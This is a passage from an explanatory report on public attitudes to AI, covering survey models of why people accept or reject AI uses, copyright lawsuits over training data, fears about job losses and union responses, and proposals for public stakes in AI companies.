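The 100 applications include neither a scan reader nor an image generator, so the shares below are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose 40% of people call an AI that reads medical scans risky, 80% beneficial, 5% dishonest and 10% unnatural, and 30% say it reduces accountability. The predicted rating is 5.92 − 0.66 + 0.84 − 0.11 − 0.26 − 0.30, or about 5.4 out of 7. Now suppose a company replaces its illustrators with an image generator, and 30% of people call this risky, 50% beneficial, 60% dishonest and 50% unnatural, and 40% say it reduces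 accountability. The predicted rating is 5.92 − 0.49 + 0.53 − 1.36 − 1.31 − 0.40, or about 2.9.

People in this example reject the image generator even though they think it is less risky than the scan reader. Dishonesty and unnaturalness account for 2.3 of the 2.5 points between the two ratings. This gap depends heavily on the assumption, invented for the example, that 60% of people call the image generator dishonest. If only 20% did, its rating would rise to 3.8, just below the neutral point of 4.

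Real applications from the survey show how well the formula works:

| Organisational use | Risk | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable | Formula | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing up staff schedules | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Detecting financial fraud | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Discovering drugs | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
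| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Hiring without human review | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The match is close partly because the researchers fitted the formula to these same uses. People thought fraud detection and replacing a worker were about equally risky and about equally beneficial, but the acceptability of the two uses differed by almost two points. In the formula, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability explain about 1.2 of those points. The formula leaves most of the rest unexplained, perhaps because none of the five descriptions mentions that somebody loses a job.

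The weights on benefit and accountability seem to differ between personal and organisational uses. For personal uses, benefit had the largest weight of all (2.72), and reduced accountability had almost none (−0.11). For organisational uses, accountability clearly mattered, but the weight on benefit was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The wording may explain some of this, because "It creates benefit to someone" doesn't specify who benefits. Replacing a worker fits that description, as 63% of respondents recognised, but the benefit goes to the employer. A person who asks a chatbot to plan a party benefits personally.

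The concern about accountability resembles what Germans wanted from regulation. When Brauner and colleagues asked for the single most important focus of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

### Why people reject AI that they do not think is dangerous

Only 19% of the American respondents thought it risky to use AI to make an online dating profile look more attractive or successful, but 84% thought it dishonest, and it scored 3.23 for acceptability. A third thought a sexual relationship with an AI robot was risky, 94% thought it unnatural, and it scored 1.99. By contrast, 79% thought it risky to rely on AI to manage personal finances, but almost nobody thought it dishonest or unnatural, and it scored 4.25, slightly on the acceptable side.

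The same pattern appears for creative work in two other countries. In the German survey, AI art was one of the few developments that people rated as low risk, but they also thought it useless and viewed it negatively. For *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) asked 923 adults in Switzerland how much of each of 17 tasks AI should do, from 0% (all human) to 100% (all AI). Participants also rated how risky an error would be and how objective each task was, meaning how far it depends on facts rather than personal judgement.

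Respondents rated composing a song the least risky of the 17 tasks (25 out of 100) and making a medical diagnosis the riskiest (72), yet they wanted AI to do 33% of the work in both. They considered the diagnosis objective and the song mostly subjective, so they limited AI's share because of risk in the first case and subjectivity in the second. Exam grading isolates the effect of subjectivity better, because respondents thought errors were about as risky in maths as in essays. They wanted AI to do 49% of the grading in maths, which they considered more objective, and 33% in essays.

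Across the 17 tasks, people wanted more AI in tasks they rated as more objective and less in tasks they rated as riskier (standardised weights of 0.80 and −0.70). Together, objectivity and risk explained half of the variance in how much AI people wanted. (The article's abstract says that subjectivity raised acceptance, which contradicts its results.) Only songs and novels were rated as more subjective than objective, so the estimate for objectivity depends heavily on two tasks. Objectivity also does not explain why people wanted the least AI in court judgments, which they rated as more objective than most tasks.

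Trust in AI mattered much less for creative tasks than for objective ones. A model based on people's trust in AI, in other people and in the authorities explained 25% of the variance in how much AI they wanted for objective tasks, but only 6% for songs and novels. Michel and Siegrist point out that listeners can judge a song for themselves, while patients usually can't judge a diagnosis. Evidence that an AI is reliable should therefore persuade more patients than music listeners. A safety test also wouldn't address the objection that an AI-written dating profile is a lie.

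Dread risk and unknown risk describe what makes a hazard feel risky, and they were not designed to capture such objections. In the American data, perceived risk was almost uncorrelated with dishonesty (0.04) and only weakly correlated with unnaturalness (0.18). Reduced accountability overlaps more with risk (0.49), probably because people cannot control a decision that nobody answers for. Unnaturalness is close to "Tampering with Nature", which Sjöberg said the original scales had missed. Dishonesty is the most distinctive addition, since it hardly applies to hazards such as X-rays or bicycles.

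*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, the largest collection of ratings on the older scales, which covers 1,004 hazards rated by thousands of English speakers. The nine traditional qualities explained 82% of the variance in how risky people found the hazards. But dread and unknown risk did not form two clearly separate dimensions. One main dimension accounted for most of the explained variance, and newness and lack of knowledge were related to it at least as strongly as to the second. Adding data on the words people associate with each hazard raised the explained share to 91%, apparently because those associations reflect emotional tone and familiarity that the nine questions don't capture.

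Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 hazards in Hussain and colleagues' study, though the article's text doesn't give its score. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. That would put it near nuclear power on Slovic's map, high on both unknown and dread risk. But a single position for AI would not be very informative, because Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, and one score has to cover uses that people judge very differently. Among the organisational uses in Eriksson and colleagues' study, the share of people who ticked "risky" ranged from 13% for staff schedules to 97% for letting AI decide whether to launch conventional weapons.

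### How far to trust the models

Figures like 96.4% and 91.4% describe averages, so Sjöberg's criticism of the psychometric paradigm applies to them too. About 230 Germans rated each statement, and about 70 Americans rated each application. In the American data, differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings, and a model based only on each application's average rating cannot explain more than that. In Germany, age, gender and attitudes to technology together explained only about 7% of the variance in people's overall judgments of AI. The models can predict that the public will dislike AI hiring, but they are much less useful for predicting which people will.

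The percentages also depend on what is on the list. A list that includes both launching nuclear weapons and drawing up staff schedules has a lot of easily predictable variation. Several of the German statements, such as "is misused by criminals" and "improves our health", already imply a judgment in their wording. A list of 71 closely matched business uses would probably produce much lower percentages.

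A halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every specific answer, is a more serious problem. Germans' ratings of personal risk and of harm to society were so closely correlated (0.93) that Brauner and colleagues dropped the second question. Ratings of usefulness and overall value had a correlation of 0.90, so "useful" and "positive" may be nearly the same answer given twice. This could explain why two qualities were enough in the German study while the American study needed five. Germans who found AI art fraudulent could express that only by rating it useless or negative.

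Eriksson and colleagues tried to remove the halo effect. For each application, they calculated the share of people who selected each quality, separately for those who found the application acceptable and those who did not, and then averaged the two shares with equal weight. Suppose that 70% of an application's opponents and 30% of its supporters call it risky. If 90% of people oppose it, 66% of all respondents call it risky, and if 10% oppose it, 34% do. The adjusted share is 50% in both cases, so it can't rise just because the application has more opponents.

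With these adjusted measures, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variance in acceptability. This is below the 50% bar the researchers had set for their main test, yet they still describe it as high predictive power. That description is generous, but the test is also harsh. If an application has many opponents because it strikes people as dishonest, the adjustment discards some of the evidence. And when nearly all 70 raters agree, splitting them into two camps leaves very few people in one of them. The true figure is probably well above 46.6% and well below 91.4%.

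Supporters and opponents largely agreed on which applications were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability more (0.66), but agreed little on which were more beneficial (0.20). People who call an AI beneficial may therefore mostly be expressing approval of it.

The ratings are also quick reactions, and some make no sense if taken literally. In the German table, respondents rated AI that decides on hiring and dismissal slightly worse than AI that destroys humanity, presumably because they found the second idea unbelievable or too remote to have much feeling about. The experts gave AI that destroys humanity −81, one of their worst scores.

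All three samples came from online panels, which exclude people who are not online and probably include too many who are comfortable with computers. The Swiss sample also excluded people over 69, and older Germans saw more risk and less benefit in AI. The surveys may therefore overstate acceptance somewhat, but this should have less effect on the ranking of uses, which is broadly similar across the three countries. Respondents in all three reject AI hiring and are wary of AI in the courts.

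None of the three studies was an experiment, so their weights describe associations. Eriksson and colleagues had people tick the qualities before rating acceptability, which may have encouraged consistent answers. An experiment could test the effect of accountability by telling some participants that a named manager signs off every AI hiring decision and telling others that nobody does. The closest existing research on these questions is the call-centre experiment by Langer and colleagues, which randomly varied the task.

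### Does experience make people more accepting?

Among the Americans in the five-quality study, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). The link between experience with a particular use and acceptance of it was stronger for personal uses (a typical correlation of 0.34) than for organisational ones (0.21). People who had experienced a use saw more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness, and these perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link. The most familiar uses were also the most accepted. Customer service without human involvement, the use people had encountered most often, scored 5.12 for acceptability, even though few customers ask for it.

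Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and also found that people's worry about AI was associated with whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT. They cite one exception from earlier work by Horowitz and colleagues, who found that people who knew more about AI and had more experience with it were more supportive of driverless cars and AI surgery, but not of autonomous weapons.

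As in the Annenberg survey, people who already like AI may use it more. People choose their chatbots but not their employer's scheduling software, so the weaker link between use and approval for organisational AI suggests that some of the link for personal AI comes from self-selection. Americans' concern about AI has also stayed level while chatbot use has spread, which is evidence against a large reassuring effect from use. Either experience changes few minds, or something else was worrying people at the same time.

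## How did training data become a political grievance?

Developers train generative models on enormous amounts of human work, mostly books, articles, photographs and songs. A language model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Image models learn in a similar way to remove random noise that developers have added to pictures, and music models learn from recordings. Developers copied many of these works from websites and some from pirate libraries, usually without asking the people who made them.

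Many of those people call this theft. Few would say the same of a weather model trained on satellite and weather-station measurements, or a fraud detector trained on a bank's own records. The charge depends on the developer both copying someone's work without permission and building a system that competes with the person who made it.

Narrow AI can occasionally meet both conditions. Ross Intelligence, a defunct American start-up, used editorial material from the legal database Westlaw to train a tool that found relevant passages in court opinions (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The judges stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling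 May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

### A profession's anger and the public's sympathy

In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of groups representing actors, musicians, writers and other creative workers, released an AI poll it had commissioned. Guardrails on AI and copyright protection had support across party lines, and both were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology (Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). In an earlier poll for the campaign, 87% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said developers should get permission before training for-profit models on the work of writers and artists (Hot Air (2025), *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails*).

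The polls' sponsor campaigns for the view that they support. People can also easily agree that companies should ask artists before training on their work when the question doesn't mention a cost, such as a more expensive chatbot. People seldom raise the subject unprompted. In Cheng and colleagues' 2023–24 study of Americans' metaphors for AI, hardly anyone compared AI to a thief.

Many people may not know where training data comes from. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Participants read scenarios, based on real incidents, in which Waso failed in one of 12 ways. In a scenario about hallucination, or making things up, Waso cited a local law that did not exist. In the scenarios about data collection, it reproduced long excerpts from paywalled news, or gave a real person's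 name, address and phone number to a user looking for somewhere fun to go.

Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of those that come from developers' earlier choices, including how they collect data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use generative AI competently without knowing about the potentially harmful ways companies develop it. The survey is better evidence of ignorance than of indifference, because the scenarios tested whether people noticed a data problem and none of the data scenarios involved an artist.

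The grievance looks more like the anger of an organised profession with wide public sympathy than mass anger. Sympathising takes little effort. In a survey of 1,007 American adults by Angus Reid Forum USA, 55% preferred artists not to use AI in their creative work, but 58% had not directly supported any artist beyond things like streaming their music. The Human Artistry Campaign calls AI copyright "a vote-moving issue". Legislators probably do risk little by siding with artists, but people who agree with a statement in a poll do not necessarily vote on it.

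### From protest to court

Creative workers already had unions, trade associations and famous members, so they could organise quickly. In 2025 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from the AI company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, released a silent album with contributions from Kate Bush, Hans Zimmer and The Clash. It reached number 38 in the UK album charts, and in March 2026 he released an "empty" book, *Don't Steal This Book* (Copyright Alliance, *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*). In the United States, around 800 artists, writers, actors and musicians signed on to a campaign against AI companies' use of their work (Sato, *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future*).

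The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 65 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by 5 December 2025 (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*, 2025) and 138 by 29 August 2026 (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States*, 2026). Copyright owners filed eight more in November 2026, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026).

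The judges who have ruled on fair use have reached different answers. This table updates a summary that the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) gave in July:

| Case | Ruling on training | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters (Westlaw's owner) v. Ross | Not fair use | Ross lost its appeal in September |
| Authors v. Anthropic | Fair use, but keeping pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
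| Authors v. Meta | Fair use, because the authors' lawyers built too weak a record | Other issues headed for trial |
| New York Times and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft | None yet | Before a judge in New York |

Authors who sued Anthropic reached the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, even though Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that the company could lawfully train its chatbot Claude on their books. He also ruled that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". Anthropic faced possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars and settled before the trial (Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026)).

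Anthropic's settlement covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, four times the usual legal minimum of $750, and owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). To qualify, a book had to come from one of two pirate collections and be on the US copyright register, so authors whose books were unregistered got nothing. Authors gave up claims only over past copying, and can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic paid for piracy, but the settlement left open whether it needs authors' permission to train later models.

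The money has also caused quarrels among the people due to receive it. Some called the payments a "pittance" (Ars Technica, *Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval*, 2026). In September some authors learned by email that other parties had claimed part of their share (Jordan News, *Authors Object to Publishers' Claims Over Shares of Anthropic Settlement*, 2026). Payments will start no earlier than the end of 2026, and Anthropic will pay into the fund until September 2027 (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic*, 2026).

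In the New York case, Judge Sidney Stein will soon decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use. In November he accepted 56 briefs from outside parties, which *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) sorts by side. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had also backed California's vetoed AI safety bill SB 1047, supports the Times, as do the Writers Guilds, record companies and book publishers. Technology trade associations support OpenAI, as do the American Library Association, the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the writers' organisation Authors Alliance. Training data thus divides groups that might otherwise be allies against large technology companies. News publishers are divided too. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of those suing AI companies and those selling them licences.

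### Legislators in Britain and the American states

British artists have fought mainly over a proposed law. In December 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception that would let AI developers train on any work unless its owner had opted out. Elton John and Dua Lipa joined the campaign against it. More than 10,000 people and organisations answered the consultation. Of these, 95% wanted either stronger copyright with mandatory licensing or no change, and 3% supported the opt-out plan (The Guardian's *Boost for artists in AI copyright battle*).

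Consultations attract people with a stake in the outcome, so those figures reflect how well the campaign organised more than what the British public thinks. They still influenced ministers, who dropped their preference for the opt-out and promised proposals by 18 March 2026. By then artists had stopped the change they feared but had not won the licensing rule many of them wanted. Harfield reports that opposition to an AI copyright proposal was also building in Australia in November 2026.

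U.S. copyright protects a recording but not the sound of a singer's voice, so an AI imitation of a singer that doesn't copy a song may not infringe it. In 2024, Tennessee's ELVIS Act gave people a legal right over their voice, and California restricted digital copies of living and dead performers. These state laws gave musicians a reason to oppose preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.

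Performers are now testing state law against music generators. On 24 November 2026 sixteen plaintiffs, including the country group The Chicks, joined the singer Jason Isbell's class action against Suno, the AI song generator. They rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, and on an Illinois biometric data law, and make no copyright claims (AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*).

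### Consent, payment and disclosure

A rule requiring consent before copying would change developers' work the most, because they would have to leave out every work whose owner refused or could not be found, which probably includes much of the open web. Under an opt-out rule, developers could copy anything whose owner had not objected, and creators would have to watch for copying themselves. An opt-out would also do little about existing models, because removing a work's influence from a trained model is much harder than leaving the work out of the training data.

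Developers could keep most of their data if they paid for it. *Stealing Isn't Innovation*, by the New York musicians' union Local 802 AFM, favours licences that pay creators for authorised uses, along with a right to opt out of generative AI training entirely. The cost would depend on what counts as a work. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that news publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. If a court counted each one separately, the total would be $8.1 billion at the $750 minimum and $32.4 billion at Anthropic's $3,000 per work. Licence fees would probably be far lower than damages, but even modest fees would burden start-ups and universities more than OpenAI or Google.

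Disclosure would cost developers the least money. They would publish a list or summary of their training sources, and the European Union's AI Act already requires a summary from developers of general-purpose models. Disclosure would not stop any copying, but creators cannot refuse or charge for a use they do not know about. It would also help rivals and plaintiffs, which gives developers a reason to resist it.

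None of these remedies involves testing whether a model is dangerous. Requiring consent and payment might slow frontier AI development by making training data scarcer or more expensive, but it would burden a harmless song generator just as much.

### Fair use and national competition

Developers argue that the law already lets them train without paying. When American courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the work. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that training has a new purpose because developers copy books to extract statistical patterns, not to give people the books to read. CCIA also warns that having to pay for licences could delay or restrict AI development.

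The Trump administration has sided with OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times. In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief in the case, apparently the first time the US government had taken a position in an AI copyright suit (Insurance Journal, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*, 2026). In the brief, which does not bind the judge, the department's lawyers argued that paid licensing would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI*, 2026). They also called AI critical to national security (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026).

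The Times replies that ChatGPT's output competes with its journalism. Its lawyers say the rulings for Anthropic and Meta do not apply, because the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown such competition. OpenAI cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace Times articles (Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026)). Publishers can also point to the licences AI companies already buy as proof that unpaid training costs them income. The appeals court's ruling against Ross helps them because Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads it as rejecting fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging.

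Artists' biggest concern in this dispute is competition from AI-generated works that don't copy theirs. Thousands of AI-written romance novels could cut a novelist's sales without repeating any of that novelist's sentences. The US Copyright Office and the judge in the Meta case have suggested that courts should count this harm, which lawyers call market dilution. The law professor Matthew Sag and the Justice Department say they should not. Sag also points out that the Meta judge raised the idea without full argument from either side. If Stein agrees with Sag, he will disregard much of what creative workers are angry about, however he rules on the copying.

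The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a middle position. It told Stein that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. A ruling along those lines would protect publishers from some of the answers that substitute for their articles, but would do little for illustrators and musicians.

The argument from national competition has a different weakness, because what licensing would cost AI companies has little bearing on whether creators deserve payment. Some of the licence fees would also stay in the country, since many of the publishers and artists are American. Still, foreign developers who paid nothing would have an advantage, and neither a New York court nor a state legislature can easily make them pay. If Stein rules for OpenAI, American creative workers will have to seek most of what they want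 from legislators.

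## How does fear for jobs turn into demands for regulation?

Creative workers were among the first to argue that generative AI threatened their living. By March 2026, 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 people. Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) was the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer jobs, compared with 57% of people born before 1946.

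Pew got a similar national figure in June 2026. Park reports that 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%, level with the middle-aged, so the youngest adults may not stand out as much as the Quinnipiac poll suggests.

Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude and so has an interest in the subject, commissioned a much larger survey. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms from AI. Job loss worried 64%, more than any other harm. It was the most common fear in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", which is a broad definition of worry. Independent polls also show widespread fear for jobs, so Anthropic's sponsorship probably had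 little effect on the result.

Far fewer workers worry about their own jobs than expect AI to reduce jobs overall. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, while 48% were not concerned at all. Blue-collar and white-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs overall (73% and 71%). In Anthropic's survey, the share worried about job loss was nearly ten points higher among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone beyond high school. It was lower among people who used AI at work every day (54%) than among people who did not use it at all (70%).

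### How many jobs has AI taken?

The evidence that AI is reducing employment is mixed so far. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records and found no economy-wide job loss, but they did find a gap among young workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that shortfall is missed growth, and the gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them.

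Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or adjust for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widely used. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, called the AI explanation flawed.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. According to the report, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. Only about 700,000 white-collar jobs have disappeared since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall is jobs that were never created. The researchers suspect AI, but say higher interest rates and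 a correction after heavy pandemic hiring may also have contributed.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work than in others. But they also found that firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research that found weaker hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in both Britain and the United States.

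Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The monthly hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people. The Bank of Canada compared occupations over a longer period and did find a higher risk of unemployment since 2019 in those exposed to AI. It attributed most of the increase to difficulty finding work, not to layoffs.

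### A fear without a crowd

When a factory closes, hundreds of people in one town lose their jobs at once, and they know each other and who made the decision. The losses that economists tentatively attribute to AI are harder to trace to particular people. A graduate who gets no reply to 100 applications cannot tell whether AI was involved, and when an employer never advertises a vacancy, newspapers have nobody to interview. Outrage, in Sandman's sense, depends on someone having already lost out, but losses to AI usually appear only in statistical estimates, without identifiable victims.

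The disputed causes make it harder to assign blame. The Canadian hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026, which looks like an effect of AI. But the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, one of the Statistics Canada researchers, suspects that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then adjusted. Employers' own explanations may also be unreliable. A company that overexpanded may prefer to tell investors that AI made its staff unnecessary, while one that did replace people with AI may prefer not to say so.

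Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) describes a poll in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Because the question included acquaintances, several respondents could be reporting the same layoff.

Another obstacle is that no obvious rule would save the jobs. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour does not protect an accountant's job, and if anything, a model that passes is more likely to replace the accountant than one that fails. This may be why people who fear for jobs do not make them their top priority for government action. Anthropic's respondents most wanted action to protect privacy (56%), keep children safe (52%) and make companies liable for harm (49%). In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by five points, to 74%, while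 the share who expected fewer jobs rose by 14 points.

Almost 75% of Americans told Ipsos in March 2026 that the government should act to prevent job losses from AI, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Public Citizen is an advocacy group that campaigns for strict AI rules. The question did not ask respondents to support a particular rule. In the same poll, 66% wanted AI development to slow down and 76% said that people need to keep up with it.

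### Where unions make the difference

Unions get around some of these problems because they represent people who already have jobs, work for the same few employers and can strike. Film and television writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract under which AI cannot count as a writer and studios cannot force writers to use it. Actors struck for almost four months that year, and studios must now get an actor's consent, and pay, before using a digital copy of them. These are private agreements, so they bind only the companies that signed them.

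Drivers, warehouse workers and call-centre staff have turned more to legislators. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a trained person aboard self-driving trucks. The Communications Workers of America want callers to be able to reach a human. In warehouses, unions have campaigned against quotas that leave workers no time to use the toilet. The table shows what became of these and similar demands.

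| Demand | Law or proposal | Outcome | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on automated management | European Union directive under which a human must decide whether to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a platform such as Uber | Adopted in 2024, with national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Any automated system |
| Limits on automated management | California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, which required human review of automated dismissals | Vetoed in 2025 | Any automated system |
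| Limits on automated management | California law against warehouse quotas that prevent breaks | In force since 2022 | Any quota, with or without AI |
| Layoff reporting | New York State form that asks employers whether AI or other automation contributed to a mass layoff | In use since 2025 | Any automation |
| Layoff reporting | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in the US Congress | Introduced in 2025 | Any AI |
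| Human operators | California bills to require a person aboard self-driving heavy lorries | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 | Narrow AI |
| Human operators | Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill in the US Congress | Introduced in 2025 | Mostly generative AI |

The measures that became law mostly govern how employers treat their existing workers. Public opinion supports them, since 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor. The rules also address the objection Americans raise in surveys that nobody is accountable for the decisions of organisational AI.

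They do little for the people employers never hire, who seem to be the main losers so far. Few of them belong to a union, and only about one in ten American workers does. The federal reporting bill comes closest to addressing their problem, because it would make large employers count the positions they left empty because of AI as well as the people they dismissed. But it relies on employers to name the cause, and for months after New York added its question about AI, no employer answered yes.

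None of these rules singles out frontier AI. A simple scheduling program and the newest model from OpenAI fall under the same limits on automated management, and a developer could comply with every rule in the table without testing a model for dangerous abilities. Layoff reports could still give safety regulators an early sign that AI had begun to replace skilled people in large numbers.

### Taxing AI companies, or owning them

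Other proposals accept that AI will replace workers and try to share the proceeds. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on AI companies could fund a basic income. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather spend the revenue from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions.

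The most ambitious plan came from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a one-time tax that the largest American AI companies would pay by transferring 50% of their stock to a public fund. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for everyone in the country.

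Sanders presents the plan as a response to the threat to jobs, but another argument for it comes from the dispute over training data. This argument is that the public deserves a share because AI rests on "the creative work of tens of millions of people".

President Trump has also said that the public should own part of the AI companies, telling reporters that this "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the stakes he was discussing would be voluntary. As of June, the White House had not said how large the stakes should be or what it would do with them. Supporters in the industry have talked of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026).

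OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately pitched a government stake to the administration months before Sanders's announcement (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed Sanders's bill but conceded that it appealed even to conservatives (Ma, 2026). Despite that appeal, the bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it (Fortune, 2026).

Sanders's bill is the only one of these job-related demands that would give the public direct power over frontier AI. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would vote the fund's shares and could block company decisions. Sanders has said that Americans must be able to "slow it down". But the fund would also pay every American a dividend that depends on the value of the AI companies, so a commission that delayed a risky model might have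 to justify smaller payments to 340 million people.

Small voluntary stakes would create a similar conflict of interest but give the government little power. A 2% share of a company worth $3 trillion is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow, but 2% of the votes would rarely be enough to block a company decision. The Trump administration already holds stakes in businesses ranging from small mining firms to the chipmaker Intel. Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, could be next, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

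## How do harms to children shape AI law?

The lawsuits against chatbot companies involve identifiable children, some of whose parents have spoken in public, but nobody can identify a graduate whom a firm would have hired if it had not bought AI software. Rules to protect children from chatbots have also moved faster than rules to protect jobs, often with votes from both parties.

### The cases

A companion chatbot is a generative AI system that holds an ongoing personal conversation, often playing a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used one.

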